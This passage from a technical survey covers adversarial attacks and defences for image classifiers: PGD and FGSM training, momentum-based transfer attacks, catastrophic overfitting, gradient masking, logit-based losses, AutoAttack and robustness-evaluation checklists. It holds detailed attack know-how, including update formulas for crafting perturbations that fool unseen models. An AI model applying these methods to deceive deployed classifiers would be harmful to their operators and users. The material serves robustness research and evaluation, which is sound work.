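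When several perturbations tie for the highest loss, a training step on one of them can also raise the worst-case loss. This contradicts a corollary that Mądry and colleagues derived, which states that a step on any one of them lowers it. Suppose two perturbations tie, and raising a certain weight by t changes the loss by t under the first and by −2t under the second. If training on the first lowers the weight by 0.1, the loss under the second rises by 0.2, and so does the worst-case loss. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes this failure and a remedy from 2023 that combines the gradients from several adversarial examples. In the 2017 experiments, however, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

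### 100,000 restarts

PGD could also have failed to solve the inner problem because a deep network's loss has many local maxima within the budget, and an attack that only increases the loss might stop at a poor one. To check, Mądry and colleagues took five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each, and let every run continue until the loss stopped rising.

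For each image, the final losses from different starting points were tightly clustered, with no outliers. The maxima were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another. Along a straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. An ordinary image therefore has many different adversarial versions nearby, and PGD finds ones that are about equally harmful wherever it starts. Some perturbations even pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, which FGSM's never do.

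Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. The restarts support this conjecture but don't prove it, because the permitted region around a CIFAR-10 image has 2³⁰⁷² corners and even 100,000 starts sample almost none of it. The researchers acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could exist. Attacks with automatic step sizes and other losses later found adversarial examples that PGD had missed.

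### The same networks under one step and under twenty

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained two sizes of network in three ways and attacked each with a budget of 8/255:

| Network | Training images | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, FGSM | Accuracy, PGD with 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | Clean | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard width | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Standard width | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
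| Ten times wider | Clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Ten times wider | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Ten times wider | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The networks trained on FGSM examples appear by far the most robust when tested only with FGSM, but they got nothing right under PGD, a stronger attack. They also scored higher on FGSM images than on clean ones, a symptom of label leaking, in which the predictable perturbation reveals the correct label. The networks trained on PGD examples did much worse against FGSM but still classified nearly half of the images correctly under PGD.

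Training for that robustness lowered the wide network's clean accuracy by about eight percentage points. It used seven PGD steps of 2/255 for each batch, so every weight update took about eight gradient computations instead of one. In a separate MNIST experiment, the smallest networks could not learn the task against PGD at all and gave the same answer for every image. This may help explain why Kurakin and colleagues had gained nothing from training on iterative examples on ImageNet. They had suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

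On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, a PGD-trained network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly and 93.2% under a 40-step PGD attack. Accuracy fell to 89.3% when the attack used 100 steps and 20 restarts, so accuracy under PGD depends on how many steps and restarts the attacker uses.

The network had also learned a solution specific to this kind of image. Only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer did anything, and each set pixels below some threshold to zero. Since digits are nearly all ink or blank paper, this removes most small changes and loses little of the picture. When the researchers built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD still made it misclassify every test image. No equally simple filter works for colour photographs, so the MNIST result is weak evidence of how robust a network for them could become.

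### Fooling a model the attacker cannot see

Early results suggested that taking more steps made an attack less effective when the attacker had to work through a substitute model. Kurakin and colleagues built adversarial examples on one Inception v3 network and tried them on a second, trained from different random starting weights. Of the FGSM examples that fooled the first network, 56% also fooled the second, compared with 46% for the basic iterative method and 13% for the least-likely-class method. The researchers concluded that single-step attacks were best for black-box use.

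This ranking depends partly on which images are counted. Iterative attacks fool the first network more often, so they have more successful examples that could transfer to the second. When Kurakin and colleagues counted all the attacked images, the second network's error was 52% under FGSM and 51% under the basic iterative method. The order was reversed on CIFAR-10, where Mądry and colleagues attacked one wide, ordinarily trained network and tested a separately trained copy. The copy's accuracy was 21.3% on the FGSM examples and zero on the PGD examples.

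Plain iterative attacks transferred badly between different architectures on ImageNet. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) compared this to overfitting. Networks trained on the same task have similar boundaries between classes, but each has its own irregularities. An attack that follows the substitute's loss surface closely can end at a local maximum that the target does not share. A single step avoids these maxima but often fails to fool even the substitute.

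Their momentum iterative method, MI-FGSM, adds up gradients from successive steps. Starting from m₀ = 0, it repeats

mₜ₊₁ = μ · mₜ + gₜ / ‖gₜ‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(mₜ₊₁)

‖gₜ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. Dividing by it keeps a step with an unusually steep gradient from outweighing the rest. The step size α is the budget divided by the number of steps. The decay factor μ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep, from none at 0, which is plain iteration, to full weight at 1, which worked best. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss on the chosen label and subtracts the step.

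Suppose the scaled slopes for one pixel over four steps are in the ratio 3, 2, −1 and 2. Plain iteration brightens the pixel twice, darkens it once and brightens it again, for a net change of two steps. With μ = 1 the running totals are 3, 5, 4 and 6, which all stay positive, so MI-FGSM brightens the pixel all four times even though the third slope is negative.

Dong and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16/255. Examples built on Inception v3 fooled a different network, Inception v4, 28.2% of the time with FGSM, 22.8% with ten plain steps and 48.8% with ten momentum steps (MI-FGSM). Both iterative methods fooled Inception v3 every time. As the number of steps grew, plain iteration's transfer rate declined, while MI-FGSM's stayed high.

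They attributed the gain to steadier directions, and successive steps of MI-FGSM were more closely aligned. They also mentioned that the perturbation may transfer better because it has a greater Euclidean length when its steps do not cancel, as in the four-step example. Their comparison limited the change to each pixel but not the total length, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

Attacking several substitutes at once helped further. When Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three networks and maximised the loss on the result, 87.9% of the MI-FGSM examples fooled Inception v3, which was not one of the three. With plain iteration, 72.1% did. They compared attacking more networks to training a model on more examples. Their method won both the untargeted and the targeted attack contests at the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference.

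### How transfer attacks rank in 2026

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under common conditions. The substitute for most of them was ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet network, and the budget was again 16/255. The targets were seven other ordinary networks and five defences. A selection shows how far the field has moved since MI-FGSM:

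| Attack | What it adds | Error on the substitute | Average error on the 12 targets | Error on an adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One step | 49.2% | 28.7% | 40.0% |
| I-FGSM | Ten steps | 99.6% | 21.7% | 39.7% |
| MI-FGSM | Momentum | 99.9% | 33.1% | 40.6% |
| DIM | Random resizing and padding before each gradient | 98.7% | 45.6% | 41.4% |
| VMI-FGSM | Gradients from nearby images | 99.6% | 48.8% | 41.9% |
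| MEF | A search for flat maxima | 99.3% | 75.7% | 47.6% |
| OPS | Many random transformations and perturbations | 99.8% | 90.4% | 60.9% |

Dong and colleagues' ranking of the first three attacks still holds. The strongest newer methods mostly avoid relying on a single gradient at a single image. DIM and OPS transform the image before computing gradients, so the perturbation has to work on many versions of it. MEF looks for places where the loss stays high even if the image changes slightly, on the reasoning that a flat peak is more likely than a sharp one to exist in another network too.

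Most of this progress made little difference against the adversarially trained target. Six of the seven attacks produced error rates between 39% and 48% on it, although their rates differed greatly on other targets. Even these rates may overstate the attacks' success, because they include any errors the model would have made on the clean images.

Targeted attacks transfer less well. L2T, which learns the best combination of transformations, had the highest average success rate in its group, at 56.6% including the substitute model. But it made the adversarially trained model choose the intended class only 0.2% of the time. OPS was an exception, at 45.2%.

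Wang and colleagues warn against using such results to rank all the methods together. Many of the methods can be combined, and some do better because they compute far more gradients per step. Several attacks published after VMI-FGSM did worse than it under equal conditions, which suggests that their inventors had compared them with weak baselines. The review also recommends saving adversarial images as ordinary files before testing them, because in practice attackers often have to deliver them as files.

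Researchers still use MI-FGSM regularly. Wang and colleagues made it the default base for most of the other attacks. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) improves its transfer by also adapting the size of each step, though plain MI-FGSM can do better when there are few steps. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) includes it among seven attacks on medical-imaging models, and *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) uses it to re-evaluate methods for protecting facial privacy. A larger comparison, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), covers 98 undefended and 92 defended models and uses newer attacks, such as PGN and OPS, to represent the main families.

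## Training on one-step examples and its sudden failure

Training on FGSM examples takes about a quarter as much computation as training with seven PGD steps. Researchers therefore kept returning to it as a way to make networks robust, even though the FGSM-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues had failed completely against PGD attacks.

### Labels hidden in the perturbation

Kurakin and colleagues discovered label leaking in 2016, when they trained Inception v3 on a mixture of clean and FGSM images from ImageNet. The network classified 76.6% of clean test images correctly, but between 86.2% and 88.7% of FGSM images, depending on the perturbation budget.

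FGSM computes its step from the correct label, so the perturbation can reveal that label to the network. The researchers counted a label as leaked if the network classified the FGSM image correctly but misclassified a version made by an attack that didn't use the correct label. The MNIST network from 2014 also leaked labels, but only 79 of 10,000 at a budget of 0.3. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than that.

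The solution is to keep the correct label out of the attack. When Kurakin and colleagues took a single step towards the least likely class instead, accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 72.0% to 73.4% on attacked ones. However, a network trained this way was still vulnerable to stronger attacks, keeping 73.9% accuracy against the one-step attack at a budget of 16/255 but only 1.5% when the attack took many small steps.

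### Gradient masking and the random first step

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) examined that ImageNet network more closely in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. They pointed out that a network can achieve a low loss on one-step examples either by becoming robust or by gradient masking. In gradient masking, harmful perturbations still exist, but the network bends the loss near each image so that a single gradient no longer points to them.

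Suppose that brightening a pixel slightly lowers the loss, but brightening it by the full budget raises the loss a lot. FGSM uses only the slope at the starting point, so it darkens the pixel and misses the larger increase from brightening it fully.

The network showed several signs of masking. The one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The average gradient was longer than before (0.17 against 0.10), so the loss had not become flat. Perturbations computed on an undefended Inception v4 gave the trained network an error rate of 36.3%, compared with 26.6% for perturbations computed on the network itself.

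Tramèr and colleagues then designed an attack to get past the misleading region. It moves each pixel by half the budget in a random direction, computes the gradient there, and uses the other half for a sign step. This raised the trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps raised it to only 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than following the gradient at the original image.

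The proposed defence was to train partly on adversarial examples from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the network in training cannot distort. For Inception v3, this lowered the worst error under transferred attacks from 40.8% to about 34%. It did not protect the network from white-box iterative attacks. Training on the new random-step attack did not help much either. An MNIST network trained this way had over 90% accuracy against that attack but 18.0% against PGD.

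### One-step training returns in 2020

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, made one-step training work with a different random start. Like PGD, their attack starts from a random change δ₀ anywhere within the budget. It then takes one sign step of size α and clips the result:

δ = clip(δ₀ + α · sign(gradient of loss(θ, x + δ₀, y)))

They trained CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255 and tested them with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts:

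| Training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| FGSM, random start | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 min |
| FGSM, random start | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 min |
| FGSM, random start | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| PGD, seven steps | – | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 min |

Wong and colleagues trained a network to 45% accuracy against PGD attacks in six minutes, compared with about 80 hours for the original PGD training. Most of that saving came from general techniques for fast training, which let PGD training reach the same accuracy in 17 minutes. Using FGSM's one-step attack instead of PGD made training about three times as fast. Their claim that FGSM training was as effective as PGD training relied on the older PGD result of 45.8%, rather than the 50.7% in their own comparison.

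The robustness was real, at least on MNIST, where the researchers could check small networks with an exact method that gradient masking cannot affect. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, this method certified 96.8% of test digits for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table come from a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. A network becomes moderately robust in the early epochs (passes through the training set). Then, within an epoch or two, its accuracy under PGD drops to zero, even on the training images, while it continues to resist FGSM. A brief PGD test on one batch after each epoch detects the failure, so engineers can return to an earlier version of the network. With plain FGSM training, that earlier version had 38.9% accuracy under PGD, but only 71.1% on clean images.

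Wong and colleagues attributed the failure to a lack of variety in the perturbations. Without a random start, FGSM changes nearly every pixel by exactly +ε or −ε, so the network might learn to resist only those values. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this by forcing every perturbation in PGD training to +ε or −ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training, so the lack of intermediate values was not the cause.

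One proposed explanation is that the random start helps by making the perturbation smaller. After clipping, a step of 10/255 from a random start typically leaves each pixel about 7/255 from its original value. With early stopping, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 did about as well, reaching 45.4% PGD accuracy compared with 45.6% for the version with a random start. Training worked up to a budget of 6/255 without the random start and 9/255 with it, but collapsed completely at 10/255 even with the random start.

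Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured gradient alignment to see how far a single gradient can be trusted across the perturbation budget. Gradient alignment is the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy of it. If the loss has slopes of 3 and 4 with respect to two pixels at the image, and 4 and 3 at the copy, the alignment is 24/25, or 0.96. If the slopes at the copy are 4 and −3, the alignment is zero, and the first gradient gives no information about the second.

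In one CIFAR-10 run, the collapse came around epoch 23. Alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to zero, and FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. FGSM had been an adequate attack for the first 22 epochs, when the loss under PGD never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5% on average. When a collapsed network does better on FGSM images than on clean ones, it is using the perturbation as a clue to the label, much as networks trained on unlearnable data do.

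The collapse does not require a deep network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters, which are small patterns that the network compares with every part of the image. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise, so a tiny change to the image switched many units on or off and altered the gradient. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

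### Remedies and early warnings

The direct remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of one minus the alignment to the training loss. It prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 at every budget tested, up to 32/255. But because the penalty contains gradients, differentiating it made training take about three times as long as plain FGSM training, which removes much of the speed advantage over PGD.

*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) obtains a similar measurement with almost no extra computation. It compares the gradient used to build an adversarial example with the gradient at the finished example, which training already computes to update the weights. In one run, this measure began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated.

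SORA uses the same pair of gradients to set the step size. It computes a ratio v, the slope along the attack direction after a step divided by the slope before it. Under a quadratic approximation, the loss peaks at a distance equal to the step size divided by 1 − v. For the pixel whose loss changes by 4δ − 100δ², the slope falls from 4 to 2 over a step of 0.01, so v is 0.5 and the formula correctly predicts a peak at 0.02. In training, SORA replaces the step size in this formula with a fixed constant, averages v over recent batches, and gives each pixel a random step up to the resulting limit.

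Varying the step size addresses a fault that Teymourian and colleagues found in collapsed networks. One network trained at 8/255 resisted FGSM steps of 6/255 but failed against steps of 2/255. It had learned to classify correctly at about the distance of its training examples, but there was still a region between them and the original image where it answered wrongly.

Remedies tuned on CIFAR-10 can also fail on other datasets. One such remedy, N-FGSM, uses a wider random start and no clipping. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, it kept only 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, while SORA kept 35.5%.

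You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, change the loss instead of the attack. Let z be the logits for the clean image, z′ those for the attacked image, p the predicted probabilities on the clean image and y the correct ones. Because cross-entropy curves only gently as a function of the logits, they can prove that

loss(z′) ≤ loss(z) + (z′ − z) · (p − y) + ¼‖z′ − z‖²

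Training on the right-hand side of the bound penalises every change in the logits, including changes that do not yet cause an error. You and Lee report better robustness when they add this penalty to existing fast methods. But the bound applies only to the perturbation the attack found, so it offers no guarantee if the gradient has already become misleading.

### What happens to the weights

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM, and its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Pan then repeated the training, saving the network at short intervals, and found that the main drop took only about 75 batches, a fifth of an epoch.

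At each saved point, Pan also recorded a running average of the weights. After every batch, this average keeps 99.95% of its old value and adds 0.05% of the current weights, so it mostly reflects the last few epochs. Over 100 batches, the current weights' robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while their clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights' robust accuracy stayed between 44% and 46%.

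Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the FGSM examples at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the whole path. For pairs saved after the collapse, PGD accuracy lost between 69% and 77% of its starting value along the path, yet the collapsed network was no better at the training task than the robust one. Pan concludes that the weights drift in directions that barely change the loss, so training does not correct the drift.

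This fits the earlier work on alignment, which describes how the network's gradients change during the collapse but does not explain why training fails to reverse it. Pan's claim that the drift is mostly random is less certain because the supporting mathematics is informal.

There was some warning before the drop, as the agreement between the FGSM and PGD directions declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over the preceding 200 to 300 batches. Images that the network had classified by a narrow margin tended to fail first. A weak PGD test was misleading because measured accuracy rose to 86% with three steps, even though ten steps defeated the network.

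Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best value. The base method is coupled training, which also penalises differences between the logits for clean and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs without resets collapsed to about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while all four runs with resets finished between 50.2% and 50.6%. When the threshold was ten points, one run reset an epoch later, after the average had already deteriorated, and finished at 7.9%.

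The resets did not solve the problem in plain FGSM training. The averaged weights survive the first collapse, but according to Pan the drift there has a consistent direction and eventually moves the average too. The guarded run finished at 38.3%, about the same as the averaged weights without resets. The evidence is weak even for the coupled method, since four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. One unguarded run failed on test images while its held-out accuracy remained high, and the guard would not have detected that failure.

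### One step against many in 2026

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty methods with the same network, training schedule and data. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255, averaged over three runs:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 min |
| FGSM, random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 min |
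| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 min |
| LIET (less label information in the attack) | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 min |
| NuAT (coupled logits) | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 min |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 min |
| PGD, averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 min |

Plain FGSM scores well above zero because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best on held-out images. Pan and Yao say that one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but their one-step methods used averaged weights, so the fair comparison is with the last row, where PGD also used them. The best one-step methods come within half a percentage point of that row's score in roughly 40% of the training time. Pan's later guarded method reaches 50.45% in about half of PGD's training time.

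The time savings are less dependable on harder datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has smaller pictures and fewer classes than ImageNet, LIET scored 19.9%, against 19.8% for PGD with averaged weights, and trained in 40% of the time. NuAT, the strongest one-step method in the CIFAR-10 table, scored only 10.2%, and GradAlign took longer to train than PGD.

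## Where cross-entropy misleads, and what these attacks show as baselines

One-step adversarial training can distort a network's loss until its gradients no longer point to harmful changes to the input. Gradient attacks can also fail when a network is so confident in its answer that the computer stores the tiny gradient of cross-entropy as zero, which leaves the attack at its starting point. The network then looks robust, even though an attacker could fool it by using a different loss.

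### A gradient that rounds to zero

Let class 1 be the correct one. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the correct one, so the chain rule gives the input gradient as

g = −(1 − p₁)∇z₁ + p₂∇z₂ + … + pₖ∇zₖ

where ∇zᵢ lists the slopes of logit i with respect to the pixels. The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to 1 − p₁, so the same gradient is also

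g = p₂(∇z₂ − ∇z₁) + … + pₖ(∇zₖ − ∇z₁)

Each bracketed term is a direction that raises a wrong logit relative to the correct one, which is what the attacker wants. But each term is multiplied by the probability of that wrong class, which is tiny when the network is confident in the correct class.

With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the gradient of the wrong logit minus that of the correct one, multiplied by a weight of 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the correct logit minus the wrong one. At a margin m of 5, the weight is 0.0067. Multiplying both logits by 100 changes no decision, because their order stays the same, but the margin becomes 500 and the weight falls to e⁻⁵⁰⁰, about 10⁻²¹⁷. Single precision (32-bit) cannot hold a positive number much below 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the weight as zero. The logits' gradients are also 100 times larger, but the computed gradient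 of the loss is still zero because they are multiplied by that weight.

FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each slope, so a slope of 10⁻³⁰ still moves its pixel by a full step, but a slope of exactly zero doesn't move it at all. If every slope is zero, PGD never leaves its random starting point, and the attack only tests the network on random noise.

Rounding distorts the gradient earlier, once the margin passes about 17. Single precision then rounds p₁ to exactly 1, and the term with ∇z₁ disappears. The attack still raises the wrong logits, but its gradient no longer has a term that lowers the correct one.

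Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 defence with this problem. Nearly every entry of its gradient was zero, and a 100-step PGD attack barely affected it. When they divided the logits by a constant, which again changes no decision, the same attack measured the network's weakness much more accurately.

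### Defensive distillation

The best-known defence of this kind was defensive distillation. It trains one network with a softmax that first divides every logit by a temperature T, such as 100. It then trains a second network of the same size to reproduce the first one's probabilities at the same temperature. At test time, the second network runs without the division. Its predictions are then extremely confident, because it has learned to produce logits about T times larger than usual.

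In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that defensive distillation withstood FGSM. In the same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that a distilled network was no more secure than an undefended one. Carlini and Wagner modified a standard attack by shrinking the inputs to the softmax and making two other small changes. The modified attack produced the intended wrong digit for 96.4% of MNIST images, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average.

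Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), measured the cause. The absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in one distilled at a temperature of 100. In the distilled network, the probabilities of the wrong classes usually rounded to zero, and so did the gradient.

### Two losses built from logits

Dividing by a constant works only if the attacker suspects the problem. Carlini and Wagner also proposed a loss that leaves out the softmax. For an untargeted attack, it is

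CW = (largest wrong logit) − (correct logit)

The CW loss is negative when the network answers correctly and positive when it is wrong, whereas cross-entropy has no fixed threshold between the two. The gradient of the CW loss is a single bracket from the earlier formula, without the probability in front, so it does not shrink as the network becomes more confident.

Carlini and Wagner chose the logit loss after comparing seven objectives in targeted attacks that looked for the smallest change that would work. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* calls cross-entropy the worst of the seven, but its results are less clear-cut. On MNIST, with randomly chosen targets, cross-entropy always succeeded, while three of the other objectives failed on about half of the images. Cross-entropy needed an average change of 4.35 in Euclidean length, compared with 3.47 for the logit loss.

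Croce and Hein went a step further with the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR = CW / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction equally, so the result stays the same. The chicken picture from the three-class example, with logits of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3, shows how the three losses respond:

| Loss | Original logits | 10 added to each | Each multiplied by 100 |
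|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0 (in single precision) |
| CW | −1.2 | −1.2 | −120 |
| DLR | −0.63 | −0.63 | −0.63 |

Shifting all the logits by a constant does not affect the cross-entropy, CW or DLR loss. Cross-entropy fails when the logits are rescaled by a large factor, while CW changes in size but keeps the signs of its gradient. Croce and Hein note that a sufficiently extreme rescaling could in principle defeat CW too. Rescaling does not affect DLR, but DLR requires at least three classes.

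Neither new loss helps if the gradients of the logits themselves are useless. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes a subtler failure where one of the two terms of a margin loss such as CW has a much larger gradient than the other and pulls the attack in a poor direction.

### Choosing the step size automatically

PGD also has a step size that the user must choose, and the best choice differs between networks. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD) needs only the number of steps. It begins with a step of twice the perturbation budget, enough to cross the whole permitted range, and adds some momentum from the previous move.

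APGD decides whether to halve its step size at fixed checkpoints, which in a 100-step run come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size did not change at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. The attack therefore explores widely at first and then refines what it has found.

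Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 networks that other researchers had trained to resist max-norm attacks, using 100 steps and five restarts. A lower figure means a stronger attack:

| Attack | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, best fixed step size | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy lowered average robust accuracy by four to five percentage points, whereas automatic step sizes lowered it by only one or two. CW and DLR were close on average, but on individual networks CW was up to 21 points weaker than DLR and never more than five points stronger. The choice of loss made little difference under Euclidean budgets.

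### AutoAttack and the published defences

Croce and Hein then combined four attacks into a fixed suite called AutoAttack:

- APGD on cross-entropy.
- APGD on a targeted form of DLR, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a boundary between classes.
- Square Attack, which changes square patches at random, keeps the changes that help and uses no gradients.

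An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Researchers use the same settings for every defence, so their results are comparable.

They ran the suite on 49 networks from recent papers on defences. It found a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one, where the difference was 0.03 points. For 13 networks the drop was more than 10 points, and for eight of those it was more than 30. These six CIFAR-10 networks show the range, at a budget of 8/255 or very slightly less:

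| Defence | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| One-step training (Wong and colleagues) | 83.3% | 46.1% | 45.9% | 43.2% | 53.3% | 43.2% |
| Neural level sets | 81.3% | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
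| Adversarial interpolation | 90.3% | 68.7% | 71.4% | 37.5% | 66.9% | 36.5% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| New training loss, no adversarial training | 93.5% | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |

The first two networks lost about three points each, and cross-entropy came close to the full suite on both. The last one kept 89.5% accuracy when APGD maximised cross-entropy but fell to 0% when APGD used DLR. Its original paper reported 31.4%, so even that evaluation used a stronger test than cross-entropy alone. The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the most active units in each layer, so its output changes abruptly as pixels change. Square Attack, which uses random search, was more effective against it than either gradient attack.

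Cross-entropy did best on defences that add randomness. Croce and Hein tested nine such cases, and cross-entropy was the strongest single attack in all of them. They explain that an input barely over the decision boundary may be classified correctly again when the network's random numbers change, so it helps to keep lowering confidence in the correct class.

### What a success proves, and what a failure proves

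When FGSM or PGD fools a network within the budget, the altered image proves that the network is not robust on that input, however crude the attack. Suppose a network classifies 8,000 of 10,000 test images correctly, and FGSM finds adversarial versions of 3,000 of those 8,000. Its robust accuracy is then at most 50%, and no later experiment can raise that limit.

A failed attack does not show that a model is robust. FGSM often fails even against undefended networks. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports targeted attacks on such networks in which the attacker could use whatever perturbation budget worked best. FGSM reached a randomly chosen class for 42% of MNIST images and 2% of ImageNet images, while the iterative version succeeded for 100% and 99%. The same caution applies to poisoning, where later studies use the cross-entropy attack MaxCE as a baseline.

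Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how often researchers had mistaken a failed attack for security. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, all claiming to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence's design deprives the attacker of useful gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially, within each defence's stated limits on the attacker.

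Some of the defences included a step with no useful gradient. Rounding every pixel to a few coarse levels is one example, because a small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same. Athalye and colleagues kept the step in the forward pass but replaced it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass, a method they called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For rounding, the approximation can be a function that returns its input unchanged. Against randomised defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Where a defence ran the image through a long loop of computations that made the gradient vanish or explode, they rewrote the problem so that the attack could bypass the loop.

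PGD training was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and their attacks did not disprove its claims.

Only a mathematical proof can establish a minimum for a network's robust accuracy, and the few networks with such proofs offer a check on AutoAttack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that grew out of the AutoAttack project, lists a small CIFAR-10 network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein give a similar case on MNIST, with a proven 93.32% and 93.96% under AutoAttack. In both cases, AutoAttack overestimated robust accuracy by at most 0.64 percentage points. But these networks were built to be easy to verify, and the first classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly, so the agreement may not extend to larger networks.

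### The usual checks

As early as 2017, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) warned researchers not to rely on FGSM, because most methods that detect its examples fail against stronger attacks. Athalye and colleagues then listed warning signs of obfuscated gradients, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, turned them into part of a longer checklist. Goodfellow, Kurakin and Mądry, who had helped to develop FGSM and PGD, were among its authors. The main tests of whether an attack is working are:

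- Many steps should succeed at least as often as one step.
- A larger budget should never make the attack less successful. At half the pixel range, accuracy should be no better than guessing, because the attacker can turn every image the same grey.
- Doubling the number of steps should make little difference. If it does, the attack had not finished.
- Attacks without gradients, and attacks transferred from another model, should do worse than white-box attacks.
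- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 tries or more, should find nothing that the gradient attack missed.

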